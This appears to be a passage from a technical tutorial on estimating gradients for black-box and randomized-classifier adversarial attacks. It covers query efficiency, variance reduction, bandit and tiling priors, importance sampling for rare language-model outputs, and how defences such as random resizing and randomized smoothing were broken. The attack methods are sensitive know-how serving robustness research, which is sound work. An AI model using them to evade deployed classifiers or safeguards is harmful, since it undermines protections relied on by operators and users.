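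With 25 pairs, the estimated sign is right for only about 50.4% of pixels, if they all have slopes of typical size. But the image has so many pixels that this still leaves about 2,000 more right than wrong. Moving every pixel by $\alpha$ moves the image a distance of $\alpha\sqrt d$, while the cosine between the sign vector and the gradient is about $0.8\sqrt{N/d}$. In the product, $d$ cancels:

$$\alpha\sqrt d\times0.8\sqrt{N/d}=0.8\,\alpha\sqrt N$$

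A step of 0.01 per pixel based on 25 pairs moves the image about 0.04 along the true gradient, however many pixels it has, so for a gradient of a given length the loss rises by the same amount in large and small images. In a large image, an exact gradient would raise the loss far more than the estimate does, but the attacker only has to raise it enough to change the label.

Random errors also partly cancel across steps. If the gradient keeps its direction, progress along it grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while the random error grows only as $\sqrt T$. A thousand equal steps with a cosine of 0.0097 add up to a displacement with a cosine of 0.29, the same as a single estimate from 25,000 pairs. This assumes that the attacker steps along the estimate itself, not its sign, and does not hit the perturbation limit. PGD's fixed-size sign steps reach the limit sooner, because their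 random part also pushes pixels toward it.

The gradient turns slowly during an attack. Along the path of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, Ilyas and colleagues found that successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. If every turn were that large and in an unrelated direction, the gradient ten steps later would still have a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the first. An estimate therefore stays useful for several steps, and the NES attack uses this by adding momentum, which carries part of each previous estimate into the next step.

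### Few accurate steps or many noisy ones

An attacker with 10,000 queries can take 200 steps at 50 queries each, or 10 steps at 1,000 each. Lin and colleagues analyse this choice for a loss whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Moving along the gradient improves the loss, but sideways movement can make it worse where the loss curves, so a noisier estimate calls for a shorter step. With the best step length, the guaranteed improvement from $q$ directions, as a fraction of what the exact gradient would achieve, is

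$$\frac{q}{q+d+1}$$

Dividing the squared cosine by the number of directions, $q$, gives $1/(q+d+1)$ per direction, which is largest when $q=1$. Simple averaging therefore makes the best use of a fixed query budget when each step uses only one direction. Lin and colleagues tested this on four standard problems with 1,000 dimensions and budgets of 500 and 20,000 queries, and one direction per step always did best.

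For a large image, the formula implies that the number of directions per step, $q$, hardly matters. With $d = 268{,}203$ values, using 25 directions per step instead of one reduces the progress per direction by less than 0.01%. The reduction reaches half only when $q$ is about as large as $d$. Lin and colleagues also count directions, and leave out the query at the current input. If an attacker compares each noisy copy with that central query and has to count it, one direction takes two queries and 25 take 26. Progress per query is then highest with about $\sqrt{d+1}$ directions per step, or 518 for this image. Antithetic pairs do not use the central query, so the original result holds for them.

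Lin and colleagues also propose combining the measurements by projection, which avoids counting overlapping directions twice. Projection recovers the exact gradient when $q=d$, and on some problems it makes large batches the better choice. But random directions in a very large space are already almost perpendicular, so there is little overlap to correct. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters, projection and averaging performed almost identically.

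In the same experiment, one direction per step clearly beat 10 and 100, although the formula predicts almost no difference in so many dimensions, possibly because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?* (2026) replaces $d$ with an effective dimension, $\mathrm{tr}(H)/\|H\|$, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and the other 3,071 have 0.01 each, the effective dimension is about 1.3. The paper analyses two algorithms and finds that larger batches reduce the total number of queries for one, up to a size set by the effective dimension, but do not help the other. The best batch size therefore depends on the update rule as well as the estimator.

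### How much noise to add

With $\sigma=0.1$, the step at zero is ten standard deviations from $x=-1$. A sample crosses it with probability $8\times10^{-24}$, so the attacker will not see a success in any realistic number of queries. Even a perfect estimate would not help, because the smoothed slope is only about $8\times10^{-22}$. The attacker has to raise $\sigma$ or start closer to the boundary.

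More noise does no harm on a flat boundary, because as $\sigma$ grows, the distance in standard deviations shrinks towards zero and the count approaches $\pi d$. It does harm when the boundary is curved or when the noise reaches other regions, such as the large "cat" region that made the earlier attacker move the wrong way at $\sigma=1$. High dimensions make this worse, because noise of $\sigma$ per pixel moves the whole image by about $\sigma\sqrt d$. At $\sigma=0.1$ and 268,203 values, a noisy copy is about 52 units from the input, while a perturbation that changes every pixel by the permitted 0.05 has a length of 26. The smoothed objective would then mostly average over images that the attacker is not allowed to submit. The NES attack used $\sigma=0.001$, which moves the image by about 0.5.

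For smooth losses, Nesterov bounds the difference between the smoothed gradient and the original one by

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\,L_1\,(d+3)^{3/2}$$

where $L_1$ limits how fast the gradient can change. To reach a target accuracy $\varepsilon$ with his basic method, the average length of the trial step should be of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/d}$. That length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $\sigma$ itself should be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon/d$. Ignoring constants, moving from a CIFAR-10 image to one with 268,203 values means dividing $\sigma$ by 87.

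Rounding and noise in the classifier's output limit how small the step size $\sigma$ can be. As Ilyas and colleagues note, smaller steps make finite differences more accurate but less reliable. If each returned loss carries independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, this adds a noise energy of $\tau^2d/2\sigma^2$ to the estimate from each antithetic pair. The added noise exceeds the ordinary sampling noise when $\sigma$ falls below about $0.7\,\tau/\|g\|$. For a gradient of length 1 and output noise of 0.01, the threshold is 0.007, so the NES attack's value of 0.001 would be too small.

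*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) analyses a defence using a bound on variance. If a function's output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, its variance under Gaussian noise is at most $\sigma^2K^2$. For a smooth loss with the average subtracted, the noise energy of one sample is roughly $d/\sigma^2$ times that variance, so it is at most about $dK^2$ however small $\sigma$ is. A hard label has no such $K$, and its variance on the boundary stays at one quarter, so the noise energy keeps growing as $\sigma$ shrinks.

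HopSkipJumpAttack, a hard-label method, sets the length of the noise in proportion to $\sqrt d$ and to the current distance from the original image. Chen and colleagues tested noise 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times this length, and their proposed length gave the highest average cosine similarity between the estimates and the network's true gradient. An attacker who can see only labels cannot repeat this check on the target because it requires the true gradient.

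### What theory proves about dimension

Nesterov proved that methods using random Gaussian directions usually need at most $d$ times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods. They need more because the squared length of one directional estimate averages at most $(d+4)\|g\|^2$, so the steps must be correspondingly shorter. The result covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate local minima. For convex functions with corners, his guarantee for finite differences weakens to a factor of $d^2$. *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, the 2017 journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny, also gives an accelerated method whose error on smooth convex functions is of order $d^2/k^2$ after $k$ iterations.

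Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, show that some of this sampling is unavoidable. When an algorithm can evaluate a random loss at two points under the same random draw, it needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ iterations to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and no algorithm can do better in general. Ordinary stochastic gradients need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $m$ evaluations under the same draw, the extra factor falls from $d$ to $1+d/m$, which is close to 1 when $m$ is much larger than $d$.

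If every evaluation uses a fresh random draw, the number of samples required rises to at least the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The noise in two evaluations no longer cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and dividing by a small step magnifies what remains. Ignoring constants, a CIFAR-10 image then requires 3,072 times as many samples as it would with a shared draw. An ordinary network avoids this problem because it returns the same scores each time it is given the same input. A classifier that makes new random choices at each query does not let the attacker compare two inputs under the same draw. Linear losses are an exception, since Duchi and colleagues report roughly the same rate for them whether or not the evaluations share a draw.

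Recent work refines these rates without removing the dependence on $d$. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, study noisy function values when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For smoothness of order $\beta>2$ and a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the necessary and sufficient number of values is proportional to

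$$d^2\,\varepsilon^{-\beta/(\beta-1)}$$

As $\beta$ rises, the exponent of $\varepsilon$ approaches $-1$, but $d^2$ remains. Extra smoothness makes high accuracy cheaper and does nothing for large inputs.

Classifier losses are not convex in the input, so these methods can usually guarantee only a point where the gradient is small. For smooth losses with noisy evaluations, *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) recovers the classical count of order $d\,\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a gradient of length $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, while allowing more frequent extreme errors than earlier proofs did. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) assume only that the loss cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Their bound on the average squared gradient of the smoothed loss is proportional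 to $\sqrt{d^3/T}$ after $T$ steps, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given level grows as $d^3$.

These are worst-case guarantees for finding an optimum or a flat point. An attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, which often happens long before the search reaches either one. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the number of queries grows with dimension than to how many queries an attack will use.

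### Why long sequences add noise

Some attacks sample a sequence of choices, such as the words of a text, and some classifiers make many random choices in a row. The score function of a sequence is a sum with one term per choice. When one input affects every choice, each additional choice adds variance to the gradient estimate, even if it has no effect on the loss.

The earlier random gate shows how much. Suppose there are $T$ such gates, but the loss depends only on the first. At $x=0$ the true gradient is still 0.25, but every gate adds $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ to the score function, and the variance of one sample works out as

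$$\frac{T}{8}-\frac{1}{16}$$

With one gate, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is 0.25, the same size as the gradient. With 100 gates it is 3.5, and the attacker must average 199 samples to bring it back to 0.25. All the extra noise comes from the 99 gates that do not matter.

A long sequence can also add noise through the loss. Mohamed and colleagues show that if the loss is a sum of $D$ terms, the variance can grow as $D^2$, even when most of the terms are unrelated to the parameter. They recommend removing the unrelated terms before multiplying by the score function. This requires knowing which terms a choice can affect, and a classifier that returns one number for the whole text doesn't provide that information.

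Reusing old samples makes the problem much worse, because each sample must be weighted by a likelihood ratio that is the product of one ratio per choice. If each ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the average product is 1, but after 1,000 choices a typical product is about 0.007. A few rare samples with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Glynn's remedy of drawing fresh samples requires the attacker to make new queries at every step.

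## What reduces the number of samples?

Much of the noise in a log-derivative estimate comes from the overall size of the loss, which is unrelated to the gradient, and an attacker can remove most of this noise with few or no extra queries. Larger reductions in the number of samples require some advance knowledge of where the gradient points, and they usually make the estimate biased.

### Subtracting a baseline

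A baseline is a number $b$ that the attacker subtracts from every loss. Because the score function $s$ averages zero, a constant baseline leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L-b)\,s\big]=\mathbb{E}[L\,s]-b\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[L\,s]$$

For the random gate at $x=0$, a baseline of 0.5 removes all the variance. An open gate contributes $(1-0.5)\times0.5=0.25$ and a shut gate contributes $(0-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$, so every sample equals the true gradient. If the losses are 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, a baseline of 10.5 also removes all the variance.

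Minimising the variance over $b$ gives the best constant, which is an average of the loss weighted by the squared score:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

Many people use the plain average loss instead. Graduate Descent's *The likelihood-ratio gradient*, a blog tutorial, calls this better than nothing, but Mohamed and colleagues warn that a running average of the loss can do worse than no baseline. This happens with a gate that opens 90% of the time, where the average loss is 0.9 but the best baseline is 0.1. With no baseline, a one-sample gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 0.03, and subtracting 0.9 raises it to 0.24. The choice matters much less for Gaussian noise on an image, because $\|s\|^2$ is nearly the same for every sample, so the average loss is close to the best constant.

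The attacker doesn't know the average loss in advance. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, compare each sample with the average of the others in its batch:

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(L_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}L_j\Big)\,s_i$$

This leave-one-out baseline needs no extra queries and keeps the estimate unbiased, because the other samples are independent of sample $i$. Blondel and Roulet give an equivalent form that subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$. Dividing by $N$ makes the estimate slightly too short on average but does not change its direction.

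Estimating the baseline adds some noise of its own. Compared with subtracting the exact average loss, *Look Back* (2026) gives the extra variance, here for one adjustable number with gradient $g$, as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]+g^2}{N(N-1)}$$

With two samples of the gate at $x=0$, the leave-one-out estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, against 0.18 with no baseline. The standard deviations are equal at three samples, and leave-one-out is better from four onwards. When the losses are 11 and 10, leave-one-out is already better at two samples, with 0.25 against 3.7. In a batch of 50 image queries, the extra variance is only about 2%.

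Using a moving average of losses from earlier steps as the baseline also keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, but the average lags when the loss changes. In language-model training, *Back to Basics* (2024) found leave-one-out much more effective than a moving average, though it requires several samples for each prompt. Leave-one-out becomes biased if a sample's loss depends on the rest of its batch, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. An attacker who replaces losses with their ranks within the batch creates this dependence.

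For discrete choices, an attacker can also avoid evaluating the same outcome twice. Ten draws from a gate that opens 90% of the time are mostly repeats, and if the loss is deterministic, repeats add no new information about it. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) derives an unbiased estimator that uses samples drawn without replacement and needs no additional model evaluations for its baseline.

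### Pairs of opposite noise

Gaussian noise is as likely to be $-z$ as $z$. Averaging the estimator over both signs gives

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma z)\,z\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+\sigma z)-L(x-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z\right]$$

The fraction is a central difference, which measures the slope along $z$ from one query on each side of $x$. Buesing, Weber and Mohamed show in *Stochastic Gradient Estimation With Finite Differences* that gradient estimates from these antithetic pairs stay unbiased for the smoothed objective even when the loss has jumps, if the noise is symmetric. When they fitted a simulated predator–prey system to noisy data, their finite-difference estimator beat single-sample estimators, with or without a baseline, for the same number of simulator runs.

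Whether pairs save queries depends on the shape of the loss around $x$. Any loss splits into an even part, which is the same at $x+\sigma z$ and $x-\sigma z$, and an odd part, which changes sign. Only the odd part affects the gradient, and the pairs cancel the even part, which includes any constant and most of the curvature. But each pair uses two queries, so it gives a less noisy estimate than two independent samples only if the even part causes more noise than the odd part.

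With a loss of 2.3 and $\sigma=0.001$, the constant causes almost all the noise, so pairs need far fewer queries. For a hard label at a flat boundary, the constant and the odd part cause equal noise, so pairs save no queries, whereas subtracting a baseline of one half halves the number needed. Any saving from pairs has to come from an even part of the loss, because if the loss is exactly odd, the second query only repeats the first with the sign reversed. Buesing and colleagues, however, expect pairs to help most when the loss is roughly odd.

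When the loss is nearly linear, the attacker can measure more directions with the same number of queries by comparing every noisy copy with a single query at $x$ instead of using pairs. Fifty queries then measure 49 directions instead of 25. Pairs are worthwhile when $\sigma$ is large enough for curvature to matter.

Differences work best when nothing else changes between the two queries. The variance of a difference between losses $A$ and $B$ is

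$$\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Using the same random draw to evaluate both losses, a technique called common random numbers, can reduce the number of samples an attacker needs when the classifier makes random choices. Suppose those choices give each loss a standard deviation of 0.1. With independent draws, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.14. If they share a draw and have a correlation of 0.99, it falls to 0.014, and the attacker needs a hundredth as many samples to average this noise away. The technique adds no bias or queries, but it requires control of the random seed, which a remote service rarely offers. Mohamed and colleagues show that some ways of sharing noise raise the variance, depending on the loss.

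### Control variates and relaxed models

A baseline subtracts the same number from every loss. A control variate subtracts a function $h(z)$ that imitates the loss, and then adds back the gradient of its average:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathbb{E}\big[(L-h)\,s\big]+\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[h]$$

This estimator is unbiased for any suitable $h$ whose average gradient the attacker can compute or estimate without bias. Mohamed and colleagues show that, for control variates in general, the best scaling leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the control and the quantity it corrects. For example, 19% of the variance remains at a correlation of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5. Estimating the scaling from the same samples adds a bias that is usually small and shrinks as the batch grows.

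The methods REBAR and RELAX build $h$ from a relaxed model, in which smooth operations replace discrete choices. The random gate opens when $x$ plus a random number is above zero. Replacing this threshold with a steep S-shaped curve gives a gate that can be partly open, and the attacker can differentiate through it. Used alone, the relaxed gradient is biased because the real gate is never partly open. Both methods correct it with the same formula:

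$$\big[L(b)-h(\tilde z)\big]\nabla\log p(b)+\nabla h(z)-\nabla h(\tilde z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy value that set the gate to state $b$, and $\tilde z$ is a fresh value drawn from those that would have produced the same state. The last two terms are pathwise gradients. REBAR uses the loss of the relaxed model as $h$, so it needs white-box access and two more passes through the model for each sample. RELAX can train a separate neural network as $h$, so it needs only the loss of the sampled outcome, but the training adds computation.

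### When a biased direction is better

An attacker can also train a substitute network to imitate the target and use its gradient. If this gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true gradient, using it as a control variate with the best scaling removes a quarter of the variance. For an image with 268,203 values and 25 antithetic pairs, that raises the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient from 0.0097 to only 0.011.

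The substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the true gradient. It is biased, and more queries would not correct the bias, but it is a far better direction for the next step than the unbiased estimate. The unbiased estimate does so badly because it must correct for everything the substitute missed, and 25 noisy measurements make that correction very inaccurate.

A compromise is to measure the slope along the substitute's gradient, then use the remaining queries on directions perpendicular to it. For this image, a direction with a cosine of just 0.1 is as useful as about 2,700 random ones. Training the substitute usually takes queries too, because the attacker uses the target to label the training data. Ilyas and colleagues note that substitute-based attacks tend to use more queries overall than gradient estimation, but become more competitive as the attacker reuses the substitute on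 more inputs.

### Searching fewer dimensions

Another way to use advance knowledge is to search only some of the possible perturbations. If a matrix $A$ turns $k$ adjustable numbers into a full perturbation $Aw$, the attacker estimates the gradient with respect to $w$, and the number of queries grows with $k$ instead of $d$. The estimate is unbiased for the part of the gradient inside this subspace but misses everything outside it. When the columns of $A$ are perpendicular and of equal length, its overall cosine is approximately

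$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+k+1}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the full gradient and its projection onto the subspace.

Ilyas and colleagues gave all the pixels in a square tile the same value in each colour channel. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and in 5,000 ImageNet images the tile-averaged gradient stayed fairly well aligned with the original even for large tiles. Tiles of six by six pixels reduce the number of values to estimate from $d = 268{,}203$ to $k \approx 7{,}500$. With 25 pairs of samples, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients rises from 0.0097 in the full space to 0.058 within the tiled subspace. Tiling therefore helps if $c$, the cosine between the tile-averaged gradient and the original, is above about 0.17. A random subspace of the same size would gain nothing, because its $c$ would be $\sqrt{k/d}$, also about 0.17, so the saving comes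 from the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

The team also looked for a sparse representation of the gradient, in which a few large numbers capture most of it. With such a representation, compressive sensing methods could recover the gradient from few measurements. They found no significant sparsity in raw pixels, wavelets or principal components.

Perpendicular directions help once the subspace is small. They raise the squared cosine from $N/(N+k+1)$ to $N/k$. This makes no visible difference for 25 directions in 7,500 dimensions, but with 7,500 directions it raises the cosine from 0.71 to 1. Making the directions perpendicular takes computation but no extra queries. It adds no bias for Gaussian smoothing if the attacker orients the set at random and gives each direction the random length of a Gaussian vector.

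Ilyas and colleagues combined tiling with gradients carried over from earlier steps. Their attack borrows from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the loss of the action taken. It keeps a running direction $v$. At each step the attacker moves the image along $v$, draws a random direction $u$, and queries the classifier at

$$x+\epsilon(v+\delta u)\quad\text{and}\quad x+\epsilon(v-\delta u)$$

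where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small probe lengths. The attacker then shifts $v$ along $u$ towards the query with the higher loss, in proportion to the difference. Each step costs two queries, and $v$ accumulates information from all of them. The direction is biased towards earlier gradients, but successive gradients are similar enough for this to help.

They tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives results for the Inception v3 network. The mean number of queries is calculated over the images on which NES succeeded.

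| Attack | Failures, per-pixel limit | Mean queries | Failures, Euclidean limit | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Carried-over gradient | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Carried-over gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Averaging queries over each attack's own successes would hide part of the gain, because the carried-over gradient also succeeds on harder images. By that measure, it uses 1,781 queries under the per-pixel limit, slightly more than NES. The full method did worse than NES on the VGG16 network with a Euclidean limit, failing on 17.2% of images against 11.6%. This may be because the team reused settings tuned on Inception v3.

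### Importance sampling for rare successes

When almost every query fails, the attacker can draw from a distribution $q$ that produces more successes and correct for the change with weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[L(z)\,s(z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,L(z)\,s(z)\right]$$

The score function $s$ still belongs to $p$. The estimate is unbiased if $q$ can produce every outcome that contributes to the left side.

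For the one-dimensional step classifier at $x=-3.09$ with $\sigma=1$, one noisy query in a thousand succeeds, and the attacker needs about 1,000 samples to reduce the sampling error to the size of the gradient. If the attacker centres the noise on the boundary at zero, half the samples succeed. A sample at $u$ gets the weight $e^{-3.09u-4.77}$, which is 0.0085 at the boundary and smaller beyond it. About three samples then give the same accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 image and a flat boundary, the same shift reduces the number of samples from about 270,000 to 1,200.

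This shift has to be perpendicular to the boundary, but an attacker who knew that direction would already know the gradient. A sideways error of 2.3 standard deviations makes the weights so uneven that it cancels nearly all of the saving in samples. An adversarial image the attacker already has may be much further off to the side than that, but starting the attack from that image avoids the weights.

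### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests importance sampling on problems where brute force could give the true answers. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, wants to estimate the chance of harmful behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The paper estimates probabilities rather than gradients, but it uses the same weights $p/q$.

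The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. Random inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or jumbled English words, with every token (a word or word fragment) drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often a model ranks a particular token first as the next one. Each model and distribution had up to 256 target tokens, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 model runs, and plain sampling with that many runs almost always gives an estimate of zero.

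One importance sampler, ITGIS, adjusts the probability of each token at each position:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\big(a_i(x_i)/T\big)$$

Here $a_i(x_i)$ is the average slope of the target's output value with respect to choosing token $x_i$ at position $i$, and a lower $T$ shifts more probability to tokens with a high $a_i$. If the new distribution doubles the probability of the tokens drawn at ten positions, the sample's weight is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001. ITGIS treats positions separately, so it can miss outputs that depend on a combination of tokens. The other sampler, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's output value.

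Wu and Hilton compared these with two methods that don't search for a successful input. One fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's output value and the highest output value. The other, QLD, splits each internal activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

They scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$. A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The averages over the eight distributions were:

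| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, with the random walk ahead on the larger models, but even the best average scores leave large errors. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. This adjustment favours methods that often return zero, which would otherwise have an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the true probabilities would not be known in practice. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and found that both importance samplers often returned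 zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalised over- and underestimates about equally, QLD was the strongest of the older methods on the two-layer model.

Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into easier stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages that each succeed one time in ten. Their method keeps the samples that pass each stage and varies them to start the next. It had lower loss than QLD when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate. Splitting needs class scores or some other measure of how close a failed sample came to passing, because a single hard label doesn't contain this information.

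Both of ARC's importance samplers use the model's gradients, so an attacker could not apply them unchanged to a decision tree or a remote service. They also have to find at least one successful input, which is the attacker's original problem. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that more advanced samplers might have performed better than the two it tested.

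### The cost that remains

None of these methods gets around the number of unknowns in a general gradient. After measuring the slope along $N$ perpendicular directions, an attacker with no advance knowledge has learned nothing about the other $d-N$ components. If every gradient direction is equally likely, the expected squared cosine of any estimate is therefore at most

$$\frac{N}{d}$$

Choosing each direction based on earlier measurements does not reduce the number of samples needed, because the unmeasured part of the gradient is still equally likely to point in any of the remaining directions. For an image with 268,203 values, estimating the gradient's direction to within 45 degrees requires measuring the slope along about 134,000 directions.

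## Which estimator works best when the classifier itself makes random choices?

The best estimator depends mainly on whether the input affects how likely each of the classifier's random choices is. A single backward pass gives a white-box attacker a slope for every pixel, but those slopes leave out any such effect.

### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose the classifier draws $z$ with probability $p(z\mid x)$ and then has loss $L(x,z)$. By the product rule, as before, the gradient of the expected loss has two terms:

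$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x L(x,z)\big]}_{\text{fixed-draw term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,z)\,\nabla_x\log p(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{log-derivative term}}$$

Leaving out the log-derivative term can reverse the direction of the gradient. Take the earlier gate, which opens with probability $p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, but let the loss be $x^2$ when it is open and 1 when it is shut. At $x=0.2$ the gate opens 55% of the time, and the two terms are

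$$p\cdot 2x=+0.220\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(1-p)(x^2-1)=-0.238$$

The true gradient is their sum, $-0.018$. Raising $x$ increases the loss when the gate is open, but it also opens the gate more often, and the loss is much lower when the gate is open than when it is shut. An attacker who wants to raise the loss should therefore decrease $x$, but one who averages backpropagated gradients will increase it, and taking more samples will make them more certain of that wrong direction.

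The mistake has little effect at $x=0.2$, where the expected loss is almost flat, but a larger one at $x=0.1$. There, with the change limited to 0.1, moving right lowers the expected loss from 0.480 to 0.472, while moving left would raise it to 0.500.

One backward pass can compute both terms. Schulman and colleagues do this by differentiating a surrogate loss,

$$L(x,z)+\hat L\,\log p(z\mid x)$$

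where $\hat L$ is the sampled loss, treated as a plain number. For the gate at $x=0.2$, one sample of this gradient has a standard deviation of 0.48, so the attacker needs about 740 samples to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the average loss from $\hat L$ reduces that to about 195. With only two outcomes, the attacker could also compute the loss and probability of each and not sample at all.

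### When the draw does not depend on the input

If the probabilities do not depend on $x$, $\nabla_x\log p$ is zero and the fixed-draw term is the whole gradient. Athalye and colleagues attack such classifiers by averaging gradients over fresh draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. The draw can be discrete, as long as the loss is continuous in $x$ for each possible outcome.

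One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke, from Xie's team, resizes a $299\times299$ image to a random size below 331 and places it at a random position in a $331\times331$ frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie's team considered an attack on a larger set of combinations "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack, on a small fixed set, left the classifier 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step instead of listing them all, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten runs.

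Many randomised classifiers average their outputs over several draws before choosing a class. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) defines the prediction this way, with random quantities whose distribution does not depend on the input. Averaging gradients computed with each draw held fixed is still valid for these classifiers, but the attacker must decide whether to average before or after computing the loss.

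### Attacking a classifier averaged over noise

Randomized smoothing is a defence that runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and outputs the most common label. It comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

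can change the label. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee also helps researchers compare attacks, because no attack can push accuracy below the share of images with a guaranteed correct label. The closer an attack gets to that floor, the stronger it is.

Hadi Salman and colleagues at Microsoft Research used this measure in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They attacked a version of the smoothed classifier that averages class probabilities instead of counting labels. If $F(x+\delta)$ is the probability that the underlying network gives the true class of one noisy copy, there are two similar losses to maximise:

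$$-\log\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\delta)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[-\log F(x+\delta)\big]$$

The log of the average measures how badly the smoothed classifier performs, whereas averaging the logs measures how badly the underlying network performs on a typical noisy copy.

These losses can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are two classes, and perturbation A gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy, so the smoothed classifier gets the image wrong. Perturbation B gives the true class 0.99 on 70% of the copies and 0.001 on the rest, which averages 0.69, so the smoothed classifier is still right. The loss that uses the log of the average correctly ranks A higher, at 0.92 for A and 0.37 for B. The loss that uses the average of the logs ranks B higher, at 0.92 for A and 2.08 for B, because it gives so much weight to the copies that the network gets badly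 wrong. According to Salman and colleagues, Cohen's team had earlier tried to attack smoothed classifiers through the average of the logs, but the attack was not effective.

With $m$ noisy copies, Salman and colleagues estimate the gradient of the log of the average by plugging in the sample average:

$$-\nabla_x\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F(x+\delta_i)\Big)=-\frac{\sum_i\nabla_x F(x+\delta_i)}{\sum_i F(x+\delta_i)}$$

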